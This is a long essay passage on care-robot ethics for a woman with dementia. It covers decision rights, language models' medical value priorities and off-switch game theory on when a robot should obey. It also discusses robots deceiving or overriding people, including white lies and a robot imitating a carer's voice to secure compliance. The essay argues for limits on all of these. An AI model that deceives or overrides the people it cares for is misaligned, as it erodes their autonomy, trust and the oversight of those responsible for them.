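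The ways participants settled disputes also depend on memory. Frank can try the forum, dislike it and refuse to go back. Anna might try an evening shower on Monday, hate it and forget by Tuesday. The robot could then invite her to "just try it" again, and if it did so every day, the trial would become a routine she dislikes.

Prior agreements have a similar problem. If Anna agreed to evening prompts in March and has forgotten by October, the prompts feel to her like orders from a machine. Louis makes a choice if he breaks an agreement he remembers, but because Anna has forgotten hers, her refusal doesn't show whether she still accepts it. Her agreement is good evidence of what she wanted in March, and Dworkin would give it real authority if she had capacity and had considered what should happen when she later refused. Participants expected such an agreement to end the argument, but it can't.

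### Whose values the robot could follow

One answer is to put Anna's own wishes first. This treats her like any other adult, which is Draper and Sorell's main reason for favouring autonomy. They accept that people who depend on others should avoid making needless work for them, but point out that this applies at any age. *Machine ethics in care* considers a more ambitious version, in which a "moral avatar" would enhance the autonomy of people who depend on care. Its designers would not have to specify every decision, just as AlphaZero's programmers did not specify every chess move. However, Anna's carers disagree about what counts as caring for her well, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess.

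Putting autonomy first also doesn't settle whether Anna's wishes today or her lifelong convictions should count as hers. And her choices may burden other people. In the story, Louis lay on the floor for hours after a fall and developed an infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns looking after him for days.

Kropf defends relational autonomy, the idea that people form and exercise their autonomy through relationships with others. On an individualistic account, someone who can no longer reflect on their goals and act on them gradually loses their autonomy. In Kropf's view, those close to Anna can help preserve hers by working out what she wants, acting on it and taking responsibility for the decision. This makes good use of what her daughter and sister know about her, including why she holds her values.

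A robot could take over part of this work. It might notice that Anna wants to go for a walk and either tell a carer or accompany her. Kropf doubts that it could take full responsibility, because that requires being able to justify a decision to others. A robot can produce the sentence "Anna wanted to go", but it has not weighed the reasons for and against going. Kropf also limits the argument about robots to early dementia.

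One objection is that relatives often misjudge what a person wants. A more fundamental one is that the theory makes it easy to describe interference as support. Kropf suggests that a robot that stops someone falling out of a chair may even strengthen their relational autonomy. The intervention may well be right, but if the person wanted to be left alone, the robot has still overridden them. Anna's daughter could likewise say that a forced evening shower strengthens Anna's relational autonomy.

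Professional standards can guide carers even when Anna can't express a view and nobody knows her history. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) draw on a tradition that judges care by whether the carer is attentive, responsible and competent, and whether the person can respond. They distinguish the result of a care task from the value of carrying it out. Lifting someone into a wheelchair gets them out of bed, but it also helps them learn to trust their carer. A robot may take over the parts of a task that only serve the result. By this standard, Anna's robot could bring a towel, but a person should probably help her undress.

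The weakness of professional standards is that carers who share them can still disagree. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) analysed interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland about monitoring technology. Some carers wanted alarms to keep people safe, while some older people accepted that they might fall and preferred to be left alone. Conversely, some older people found alarms reassuring, while some carers doubted that it made sense to guard against every danger near the end of life. The researchers did not interview people together with their own carers, so the study can't show how often such mismatches occur in practice.

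Tian and colleagues suggest matching people with carers who share their outlook, but only above a minimum standard of care. If Anna and her carer both thought one wash a week was enough, that could be a good arrangement, but the carer would still have a duty to act on an infected sore even if they both thought it needed no attention.

Another possibility is to ask ethicists. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a robot that follows principles learned from example cases. In the original test case, described in the Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values?*, a patient refuses her medicine, and the robot must choose whether to accept the refusal, ask again or notify a doctor. The researchers started with a few cases that had clear answers and wrote a program to extend those answers to unfamiliar cases, using duties to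 minimise harm, do good and respect autonomy.

A later version has seven duties. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) score each available action, including reminding, warning, notifying someone and recharging, on all seven. They explain in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the learned principle determines whether the first of two actions is ethically preferable to the second. The robot uses these comparisons to rank its available actions and carries out the highest-ranked one.

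In a simplified, invented example, Anna's robot has learned to respect a refusal unless telling her daughter would score at least 2 points better on preventing harm. After one missed shower, telling her daughter scores no better than staying silent, so the robot drops the matter. After ten days without a shower, Anna's skin is sore. If someone scores silence at −2 and a message at 0, the robot sends the message, but if they score silence at −1, it doesn't. Ethicists could agree on the rule while Anna's daughter and carer still disagreed about the score.

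Anderson and Anderson argue in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that ethicists are likely to agree in many of the areas where people will use autonomous machines. Others can also inspect explicit principles and use them to explain the robot's behaviour. Relying on ethicists' agreement works well for emergencies, since few would object to calling an ambulance for someone who is unconscious and has not refused such help. It fails for the ham, because Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska disagree about such cases. Even if they agreed, it isn't clear why their agreement should outweigh the views of a woman they had never met.

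The remaining option is a negotiated mixture, which most of the ACCOMPANY participants tried to reach. Its great advantage is that people tend to cooperate with arrangements they helped to make. A nursing home carer told Tian and colleagues about pressure mats that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. Residents who disliked the mats performed "very acrobatic" manoeuvres to avoid touching them.

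But negotiation favours whoever can walk away. A care company can threaten to withdraw its staff and a daughter can stop visiting, while Anna needs both of them and may not remember the conversation. Some things should therefore not be negotiable, including her privacy in the bathroom and a minimum standard of care. Within those limits, it makes more sense to decide who should settle each kind of question than to follow one group's values on everything.

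### Values fixed in the factory and values learned at home

Designers have to settle some questions before a robot reaches anyone's home. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, object to designers making all the trade-offs between values, because good care depends on the person and the situation. They argue that designers should fix the intrinsic values, which are the goals of a care task, in advance. Designers should also fix some of the extrinsic values, which concern how a person wants to be treated during the task, but the robot should learn the rest in use. For bathing, they list hygiene, safety and privacy as intrinsic values, and independence, social connectedness and quietness among the extrinsic ones.

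The robot keeps a list of each patient's extrinsic values in order of priority and considers the highest first when choosing an action. It updates the list by asking the patient or their guardians, listening to what they volunteer, consulting other carers and checking its own interpretation. If Anna ranked quietness above company, her robot would put out her towel without chatting. Poulsen and Burmeister think this requires a form of machine consciousness, but an ordinary program can sort options by a list.

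The researchers tested the idea on four experts and then in an online survey, using stories about a robot that delivers medicine. People were willing to trust only the robot's decisions that they knew about. This is a good reason to tell Anna's family what the robot may decide, although it is much easier to approve of a robot in a story than to live with one.

The division of values is not fully neutral. If designers make hygiene a fixed goal of bathing, Anna can influence how she washes but not whether she does. Privacy is also on the fixed list, although people differ in how much they want and from whom. A strict order of priority also causes problems. If quietness ranked above independence, the robot might silently fetch Anna's flannel instead of reminding her with a single word where it was.

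People also disagree about what the same value requires. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines plans for a robot that would remind nursing home residents about therapy and walk there with them. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 23 people: five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In the interviews, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks. The researchers identified eight more values in what participants said, including individuality, collaboration and efficiency.

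Everyone agreed that a resident could ultimately refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting a refusal. Residents also wanted to choose whether the robot walked them back to their rooms, but a carer argued that some couldn't judge the danger and that safety should come first.

Some of the sharpest disagreements were about privacy. One resident trusted that anything they told the robot would stay confidential. Carers generally supported confidentiality, except for information about residents' physical and psychological condition. All three relatives objected to giving the robot information about the family. People also disagreed about what "respect" meant. Residents associated it with recognising their rights, while two relatives wanted the robot to show polite authority so that residents would follow it. A designer who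 programmed a robot to "show respect" would have to choose between these meanings.

Settings that seem technical raise the same questions. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, 20 people, including care receivers, carers and managers, judged a robot's navigation and drew different conclusions about its values from the same behaviour. The study recommends that engineers document technical trade-offs as ethical decisions, so that the trade-offs don't become hidden defaults. For example, how far from the bathroom door Anna's robot stops affects how private she feels and how well it can hear her call for help.

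For most values, the best arrangement is for the maker to set a minimum level of protection that people can raise at home. For example, the maker could ensure that the robot never enters an occupied bathroom except in an emergency, and Anna could have it wait at the end of the hall. She would keep the minimum protection even if a program misread her or her daughter changed a setting.

### The values a language model brings with it

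If a language model chooses the robot's actions or advises Anna's carers, it adds priorities that nobody in her home selected. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) estimated such priorities from medical decisions. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and two doctors reviewed each one. Every dilemma offered two reasonable recommendations that favoured different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital or letting them go home. They put each dilemma to 12 models ten times and to 25 doctors in the United States once.

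They labelled each recommendation as promoting, violating or neutral towards autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They then looked for the weights that best explained each decision-maker's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Each d is how much better recommendation A serves one of the four values than recommendation B does, from −2 to +2, and each w is the weight of that value. For example, if A promotes autonomy and B violates it, d for autonomy is 2. Finally, the researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

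Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the doctors as a group and between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The other eight models differed from the doctors as a group no more than individual doctors did. The shares are converted from weights and are not the percentage of cases in which someone sided with the patient. The conversion magnifies differences, since a gap of 0.26 between two weights makes one share about 2.7 times as large as the other.

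The results depend partly on how doctors labelled the dilemmas. When other doctors relabelled them, the ranking of models by distance from the doctors stayed broadly the same, but only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some models have unusual priorities than it is for any particular percentage.

Most models almost always gave the same answer to the same dilemma, even when the doctors were sharply divided. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of doctors. Each doctor answered only once, so an individual doctor might be as consistent as a model. But Anna's daughter can ask a second doctor, whereas a company may install the same model in every robot it sells.

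Telling a model what a patient values may not change its advice much. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on two medical cases, one about cancer and one about the heart, in 104 trials. Each case had one version with no stated preferences and 12 that each added a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

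When patients stated no preferences, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When patients stated their values, all four models acknowledged them every time, but their ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift on the scale, although the paper also gives an inconsistent figure of 3% to 7%. Some shifts went in the wrong direction. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not make it more responsive to them.

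A small shift isn't always a fault, because the best treatment may be the same for patients with different values. The measure also understates how far some models could respond, because a model that starts at 2 can move only one point towards gentler treatment, which counts as 25% of the possible shift. Basu used just two cases and ran each version once, and no clinicians judged the recommendations. Even so, the gap between acknowledging a value and acting on it matters for Anna, because a robot could tell her that it understands how important her privacy is and then suggest the same shower with the same carer.

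Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, and neither study involved everyday care, so the figures don't apply directly to Anna's care. But any model's ranking of her options will reflect some priorities. A designer can reduce their influence by writing down who decides what and using the model mainly to gather evidence and word messages. The model's wording would still have some influence. "Anna refused to wash again" and "Anna asked for a flannel instead" could describe the same evening, and her daughter would probably respond to them differently.

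### Limits on whoever configures or pays for the robot

Whoever controls the settings can override Anna without arguing with her. Her daughter could set the robot to repeat its shower prompt every five minutes, or stop it from calling Anna's sister. She might do this out of exhaustion rather than malice, but Anna would not know that anyone had made a decision.

Relatives may also have interests that conflict with Anna's, and the person with the password will occasionally be someone she needs protection from. If her daughter expects to inherit the house, every hour of paid care reduces her inheritance, and she could use a report that Anna is "content with the robot" to justify cutting those hours. In a UK survey cited by Draper and Sorell, 2.6% of people aged 66 and over in private households reported mistreatment in the past year by a family member, close friend or care worker.

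Many ACCOMPANY participants thought that an authority paying for a robot could reasonably take it back if the user refused to cooperate. One compared such a user to a patient who sees a doctor and then doesn't take the medicine. The comparison is fair for an able person using scarce public equipment, but Anna may fail to cooperate because she has forgotten what the robot is for. If losing it meant moving into a care home, the threat would also make her agreement worthless as evidence of her wishes, because she might accept a shower only to stay in her own house. A payer should be able to end the service for good reasons, with notice and a replacement, but never as a penalty for refusing.

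Access to the robot's records also needs limits. Draper and Sorell argue that the older person should control who sees them. Doctors should get a patient's consent before using the records to check whether the patient is telling the truth, because other patients are free to keep such things to themselves. Some paid carers in the study also feared that a robot could spy on them. A recording might protect Anna from rough treatment, but it might also show her undressed. Letting her pause the recording protects her privacy, although an abusive carer could pressure her into pausing it.

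Makers have interests of their own. A company that charges a monthly fee has a reason to make Anna rely on its robot, even if she would be better off phoning her sister. Some companies publish the principles they design by. Intuition Robotics makes a companion robot for older people living alone, and *Building a companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) analyses a document the company wrote to guide its developers. Two of the paper's authors had helped write the company's documents as part of their jobs. Publishing such principles lets outsiders criticise them, but someone independent still has to check whether the company keeps to them.

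### A scheme for Anna

The scheme below gives each decision to the person with the most at stake who is able to make it. It assumes that the daughter's power of attorney covers Anna's personal welfare. Anna makes every decision she has capacity for, except those in the rows about emergency calls and software.

| Decision | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| What to wear, which music to play, whether to wash tonight | Anna, even if she lacks capacity | Her carer can ask for a review if her health starts to suffer |
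| Who may be present while she washes | Anna | Except in an emergency, nobody may override her objection to save time |
| Whether to serve real ham | Her daughter | She must consider Anna's letters and recent requests, and ask the carer what happens at lunch |
| How to treat sore skin | Her daughter, on a nurse's or doctor's advice | Treatment should protect Anna's modesty as far as possible |
| How and when the robot prompts her | Her carer, guided by Anna's reactions | The maker sets a maximum number of prompts that nobody at home can raise |
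| When the robot calls for help | The maker and care provider set a minimum | Anna chooses whom it calls first, and nobody at home can switch it off |
| Who sees the robot's records | Her daughter | Each person sees only what they need for their own tasks |
| Changes to the software or language model | The maker | The maker gives notice, and Anna's settings stay the same |

The robot doesn't appear in the second column. It can collect evidence, carry out decisions and point out when two people have given it conflicting instructions, but it should not settle their dispute by choosing the one it estimates to be right.

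Anna also needs a way to appeal. She can't be expected to fill in a form, so the scheme should treat repeated protest as an appeal. If she objected to the same thing on three days in one week, for example, the robot would notify her daughter and her carer, who would discuss it with her when she was rested. Her carer and her sister could also start an appeal without the daughter's permission.

If they could not agree, or if the complaint was about one of them, the case would go to an independent advocate. The advocate should not work for the care provider, the maker or whoever pays for the robot, and should not stand to inherit from Anna. A court would be the last resort.

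Suppose Anna's daughter refuses to allow real ham, and Anna pushes away the plant-based version and starts to skip lunch. The carer appeals, and the advocate reads some of the letters and sits with Anna at two or three meals. The advocate can't overrule the daughter but can ask her to explain her decision. If the daughter says her mother once wrote that she would rather go hungry than eat an animal, that is a reason about Anna. If she says she can't bear to watch her mother eat ham, the advocate could suggest that the carer serve lunch when she isn't there.

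## Acting when the robot is unsure or the person refuses

The scheme lets Anna decide whether to wash tonight, but the robot still has to do something right after she says no. Her carer has gone home, her daughter isn't answering the phone, and the robot may have good evidence that Anna misunderstood the question. It has many options between giving up and insisting.

### Nine responses, from complying to preventing

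The table puts the options in rough order of how far they intrude on her.

| Response | What Anna's robot might do | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Stop prompting and leave her in her chair | It respects her answer, and she can still wash tomorrow | She may miss something she would have wanted |
| Ask again later | Try once more in the morning | Her mood or understanding may have changed | Repeated questions become nagging |
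| Offer an alternative | Bring a warm flannel | It may avoid whatever she dislikes about the shower | A string of offers can wear her down |
| Explain | Tell her that she last washed on Sunday | It corrects a mistake and leaves the choice to her | She may not believe it, or may feel ashamed |
| Persuade | Tell her how fresh she will feel | It can help her act on a value she still holds | She may be unable to argue back |
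| Distract | Play her favourite songs while the carer runs the water | It can calm her without an argument | She can't object to what she hasn't noticed |
| Decline to help | Refuse to fetch a chair for her to climb on | She can still argue or find another way | If she depends on the robot, this may amount to a ban |
| Alert someone | Message her carer | A person can judge the situation and answer for the decision | It reveals something she may want to keep private |
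| Physically prevent | Park in front of the door | It may stop an injury within seconds | It may cause one, and she can't get past |

Carers already use most of these responses. For *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (2022), Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 20 family carers and 12 care-home staff in England who helped people with advanced dementia to wash and dress. The milder responses often worked. Staff in one home left a man in wet clothes because he would have fought them, and "later it was fine". Another care worker gave a strip wash to a woman who disliked showers, and thought it let her check the woman's skin better.

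Some carers went further. One daughter kept cutting her mother's nails while her mother protested that it hurt, and one wife called the police when she became afraid of her husband. The interviews probably understate the use of force, because people who knowingly treat someone badly are unlikely to volunteer for a study about it.

The robot needs a limit on how much it tries to persuade Anna, because it may not recognise when she has made up her mind. A therapist told Zhong and Schmiedel that staff try to motivate nursing home residents at least twice, and then have to judge whether the person is still deciding. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. Gangaraju and colleagues designed escalating medication prompts, which suit someone who has forgotten what to do next but put growing pressure on someone who has refused.

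The order in the table is debatable. Distraction seems gentler than declining to help because Anna stays calm, but it gives her no chance to object. She would know what had happened if the robot told her that it wouldn't fetch the chair, but not if it played music until she forgot about the cupboard.

Complying isn't always safe either. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, includes a safety check for conversations with people who have dementia. A caregiver fails if it endorses a plan that could cause real physical harm, or if it uses coercive, threatening or dismissive language when the person is already in distress. Repeated refusal counts as a sign of distress.

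### When it pays to let Anna decide

Suppose that a shower now would be good for Anna, worth +10, with probability p. Otherwise it would be bad, worth −20, perhaps because she is frightened or unwell. Having no shower is worth 0. Anna judges the offer correctly with probability q, whether the shower would be good or bad. These numbers are invented. Since the robot can't wash her, "going ahead" means making the shower happen whatever she answers, by pressing her until she gives in or by getting her carer to wash her anyway. The expected values are

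Going ahead = 10p − 20(1 − p)

Letting her decide = 10pq − 20(1 − p)(1 − q)

Letting Anna decide avoids the bad showers she rightly refuses, a gain of 20(1 − p)q. It also misses the good showers she wrongly refuses, a loss of 10p(1 − q). The table compares the two policies, assuming she is right 85% of the time.

| p | Going ahead | Letting her decide (q = 0.85) | Letting her decide is better if q is above |
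|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 8.50 | 7.93 | 0.90 |

When the robot is 70% sure that a shower would be good, Anna's answer is worth following if she is even slightly more reliable than a coin toss. When the robot is 95% sure, it overrides her even in the morning, when she chose correctly 88% of the time in the earlier examples, compared with 55% in the evening.

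The robot may be overconfident. Suppose it puts p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.70. It expects to gain about 0.6 points per offer by overriding her, but it actually loses about 4. If p really is 0.95 and the robot lets her decide, it gives up only about 0.6 points per offer. So the robot does better to let her decide if the chance that it is this overconfident is more than about one in eight.

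The calculation also leaves out the harm of overriding someone. At p = 0.95 and q = 0.85, Anna refuses 18.5% of offers. If fear, humiliation or lost trust made each overridden refusal a little over 3 points worse for her, letting her decide would again be better.

Assuming that she judges good and bad showers equally well works against her in one important case. If she believes that she has already washed, she may refuse nine offers in ten, whether the shower would be good or bad. Her refusal then gives no information about which it would be, and the calculation favours ignoring it even at p = 0.70. Before anyone considers overriding her, the robot should show her the dry towel and the clean clothes to explain that she has not washed, because if that corrects her mistake, her next answer will be worth following.

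### What the theory of obedient robots assumes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a more general version of this problem. A robot aims to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

They proved that if the person always makes the choice that is best for them, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This is because such a person allows the action only if it is good for them, and switches the robot off if it would be a mistake. With a perfectly rational Anna (q = 1), waiting would be worth 6 points more than going ahead at p = 0.70, and 1 point more at p = 0.95.

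The result depends on the person's rationality. If the robot is certain what is good for the person, waiting is best only if the person never makes a mistake. For people who do make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about the benefit follows a normal distribution, and derive

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the robot's best alternative. The robot expects a benefit of μ, and the variance σ² measures how unsure it is about that benefit. E[π′] is how strongly, on average, the person's choice responds to the benefit, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

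Dementia can shrink the first term, because Anna's answers may no longer reflect what is good for her, and enlarge the second, because she refuses more often. The robot then has the least reason to wait for a person who objects often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a toddler travelling alone in a self-driving car should not have an off switch, but that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Anna fits neither description. She may be wrong about when she last washed, but she is a much better judge of whether she is frightened.

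*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have a reason not to defer even to a fully rational person if the two have different information. For example, Anna could reason flawlessly from the false belief that she showered this morning, while the robot has a record that she didn't. Surprisingly, giving the person more information can sometimes make the robot defer less. This result is about the robot's incentives and doesn't justify withholding information from Anna.

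A designer might try to make the robot defer by making it more uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that receive a series of orders. They proved that a robot that uses a correct model to infer the person's preferences from the orders, and acts on its best estimate, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. When the person is less rational, the robot eventually gains more from disobeying, but it takes longer to learn their preferences because their orders are less reliable evidence.

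For Anna, the robot may never reach the point where disobedience pays, because her preferences and reliability may change while it is still learning.

A wrong model is a more serious problem. Milli and colleagues simulated people who cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. If Anna's robot took account of cleanliness, warmth and the time of day but not privacy, it would treat her refusals to undress as mistakes.

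Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each order individually. If it often can't, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. Refusals that the robot can't explain are then a reason to follow Anna rather than to discount what she says. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

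### A right to refuse that doesn't depend on the robot's estimate

A designer could go further and give Anna a fixed right to refuse care. Whenever she said no, the robot would stop, however sure it was that she was mistaken. This would protect her against errors in its model, which the robot can't reliably detect because it uses the same model to judge whether she is mistaken.

A fixed right also helps keep exceptions from growing. Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues (2020), in *Involuntary Treatment in Dementia Care at Home*, analysed surveys covering 844 people with dementia in the Netherlands and Belgium. They found that 51% received care that they resisted or that went against their wishes. Most of this was non-consensual care (83%), and physical restraint accounted for 18%. *Implementation and effectiveness of an intervention to Prevent and Reduce Involuntary Treatment* includes enforced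 washing in non-consensual care.

*Autonomy conquers all* describes nurses who visited people with dementia at home. When the nurses thought it would be wrong or too risky not to intervene, they didn't necessarily regard intervening as coercion, even when they moved someone from a chair to bed against their will. The law did count this as coercion. A robot instructed to "respect refusals unless intervention is necessary" could similarly come to override refusals often without anyone noticing.

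Human carers have feelings that hold them back from using force. A clinician quoted in *Barriers and Facilitators for Caregivers Providing Involuntary Oral Care* said that it "does not feel right afterwards". The review treats this strain as a barrier to necessary care, which it sometimes is, but it also makes carers stop and look for another way. A robot doesn't feel this strain, so its designers have to build in limits on its use of force.

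Another argument for a fixed rule is that people can plan around it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) predicts that, for this reason, a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals would make binding, transparent commitments about how it will respond to commands. An extreme case in the paper involves a perfectly rational person, whereas Anna may forget any promise the robot makes. Her daughter and carer could still rely on it, and Anna might find each time that she can stop the robot with a quiet "no", without shouting.

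Emergencies are the strongest argument against a fixed right to refuse. Kubota and colleagues borrow an example in which someone climbs on a precarious chair to reach a tall cupboard. A robot that must wait for the person's approval can't step in. If Anna's kitchen fills with smoke and she says "Leave me alone", a robot that went quiet and did nothing would leave her in danger of dying, even though the rule it followed was meant to protect her.

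The best solution is for Anna's refusal to always stop the robot from prompting her about care, touching her or helping someone else to force her, but not from calling for help in an emergency. The robot should call when it detects an event such as a smoke alarm or a fall followed by silence, which it can do without estimating what she values. Someone may still override her after the call, and she may feel that the robot has betrayed her. But the decision will then be made by a person who can see her, talk to her and be held responsible for what happens.

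### The popsicles and the "bad guy"

Some carers would like the robot to say no to the person for them. For *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, Moharana, Panduro and colleagues held design workshops with 13 family carers aged 62 to 85. One role that came out of the project was the "bad guy", a robot that restricts unhealthy food or gives someone medicine they don't want.

Kubota and colleagues retell a case from this work. A woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer felt ill and wanted to eat nothing but popsicles, sometimes more than ten a day. They brought her joy, but too many upset her stomach and were bad for her blood sugar. Carers suggested that a robot could turn down her requests so that the person looking after her didn't have to. Kubota and colleagues discuss three ways of sharing control in such a case:

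- The woman has the final say. This supports her sense of autonomy, but her impaired judgement may harm her health, and the robot can't act if she is in danger.
- The robot supervises her, and limits the popsicles even against her wishes. This protects her health, but could be a step towards what two critics call "authoritarian robotics".
- The robot takes her wishes into account and warns her, explains why she can't have a popsicle right now, or changes the subject. This is less blunt, but she may not listen, understand or trust it.

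They leave the question open, though they expect people to want robots to put health and safety before autonomy, as human carers often do. They also acknowledge that a robot that skilfully distracts the woman still restricts what she can do, so the third approach can produce the same result as the second without her realising anyone has refused her.

An exhausted carer would be relieved not to have to say no ten times a day. But a robot that refuses on the carer's behalf hides who made the decision. The woman should be able to find out who set the limit and argue with them. The limit may also be wrong. If she is seriously ill and popsicles are among her few remaining pleasures, her enjoyment might matter more than her blood sugar. She and those responsible for her care should discuss this with her doctor, and they may find a compromise, such as smaller or sugar-free popsicles.

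Anna's robot could spare her daughter some of the repetition without hiding the daughter's role in the decision. If her daughter had decided against ham, the robot could say, "Your daughter asked me not to order ham. Would you like to talk to her about it?"

### Distraction and white lies

Carers of people with dementia often mislead them, usually to spare them distress or to get something done. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) asks whether robots should do the same. The paper discusses earlier research and reports no experiment. It draws on a survey of Norwegian nursing homes that found five kinds of informal restraint: diverting residents' attention, telling them white lies, persuading or pressing them, making offers, and making threats. For example, staff showed residents photographs to distract them during a wash they might otherwise have resisted.

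Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, studied what people think of such a lie. They analysed answers from 498 adults in an online study, who each read one of three stories about a deceptive robot. In one story, read by 169 of them, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon.

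Participants gave this an average approval of 22.7 on a scale from −100 to +100, although 93 of the 169 called it deceptive. A cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest scored −74.6. When asked how they would justify the lie to Maria, 64 participants mentioned preventing harm and 34 sparing her feelings, while ten thought nothing could justify it.

This is weak support for letting robots lie. The standard deviation was 59.4, so many people disapproved despite the positive average. Participants also read that the truth might bring back painful memories, and that the robot had to answer because Maria would ask again. The story included no example of a kind answer that was also true. The participants, whose average age was 37, were judging a lie told to somebody else.

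*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies of robots and people with dementia. It notes that judgements about acceptable deception in dementia care mostly come from carers and researchers, and that the few studies of people with dementia rely mainly on their later reflections. It also describes a ranking by Dresser that runs from distraction and going along with a false belief to outright lies, which are justified only as a last resort to protect the person from physical or psychological harm.

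The best argument for white lies is that the truth can be cruel when someone can't remember it. If Anna asks for her mother every evening and the robot tells her each time that her mother is dead, she may grieve each time as if she had just heard. Refusing to answer can frighten her too. Cox and colleagues also note that people's worries about deception sometimes fade when they see robots in use. In one study in nursing homes, most of those involved became comfortable with robot pets, even though some residents might believe the pets were alive. But believing a robot pet is alive is much less serious than being told something false about a dead parent.

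One argument against giving a robot this freedom is that it would have to judge who could bear the truth and when. Anna may be able to bear it at ten in the morning but not at seven in the evening. Lies can also lose their effect when repeated, as Cox and colleagues point out, so the robot would have to keep inventing new ones. Some deception makes up for a shortage of staff, and a robot that made deception easier could hide the shortage. If Anna caught the robot lying, she might not believe it when it warned her about a fire.

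Lying to get Anna to cooperate is worse than lying to comfort her. Suppose the robot tells her that her sister is coming, and she agrees to a shower to look nice. Her agreement shows that she wants to look nice for her sister, not that she would accept a shower on an evening when nobody is coming. Kubota and colleagues describe a more powerful trick, in which a robot imitates a carer's face or voice to get someone to take medicine or go back to bed. This may well work because people with dementia tend to trust what is familiar, but it exploits that trust.

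The robot should therefore never lie to win Anna's cooperation or pretend to be someone else. When she asks for her mother, it can respond to the feeling behind the question, for example by saying, "You're thinking about your mother. What was she like?" Anna's daughter should decide in advance whether the robot answers or calls her if Anna asks directly whether her mother is dead.

Distraction is acceptable when Anna is upset and it doesn't keep her from anything she wants, for instance when music calms her after a nightmare. It is much harder to defend when the robot uses it to get past a refusal. If the robot plays her favourite songs so that the carer can start a wash she has refused, it treats her answer as an obstacle. The same songs help her go through with the wash if she has agreed to it and is only nervous.

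### Rules for Anna's robot

How far the robot goes should depend on whether anyone can undo the result, how serious the harm could be, and how much time there is. These rules are a proposal, and the situations are invented.

| Situation | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Time available | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna refuses one evening shower | Yes, she can wash tomorrow | Slight | Days | Stops, offers a flannel once and asks again in the morning |
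| She has refused all washing for over a week and her skin is sore | Usually, with treatment | Serious if an infection spreads | Hours to days | Stops asking for the evening, sends an alert the same day and tells her that it has done so |
| She refuses a tablet | It depends on the medicine | Slight to severe | A limit that a nurse or doctor sets for each medicine | Explains once, asks once more within the limit, then sends an alert |
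| She asks it to throw away a box of old letters | No | A lasting loss | No hurry | Puts the box aside, tells her so and asks again when she is rested |
| She climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard | Perhaps not, if she breaks a hip | Severe | Seconds | Asks her to step down, offers to fetch what she wants and calls for help |
| The smoke alarm goes off and she won't leave | No | Death | Seconds | Calls the emergency services and keeps telling her to leave |

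In the first three rows, the robot stops for now because waiting does little harm or because a person can take over in time. Nobody is in danger from the letters, but they need more caution than the shower because a mistake would be permanent. The robot refuses only to throw them away itself. It doesn't hide the box or pretend to have thrown it away. If Anna still wants the letters gone when she is rested and understands what they are, the decision is hers.

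The robot never physically holds or blocks Anna, even in the last two rows. If it rolled towards her while she was standing on a chair, it could cause the fall it was trying to prevent. If it parked in a doorway, it could trap her in a fire. A stronger and more reliable robot might one day justify a different rule, but its maker would first have to show that holding or blocking people prevented more injuries than it caused.

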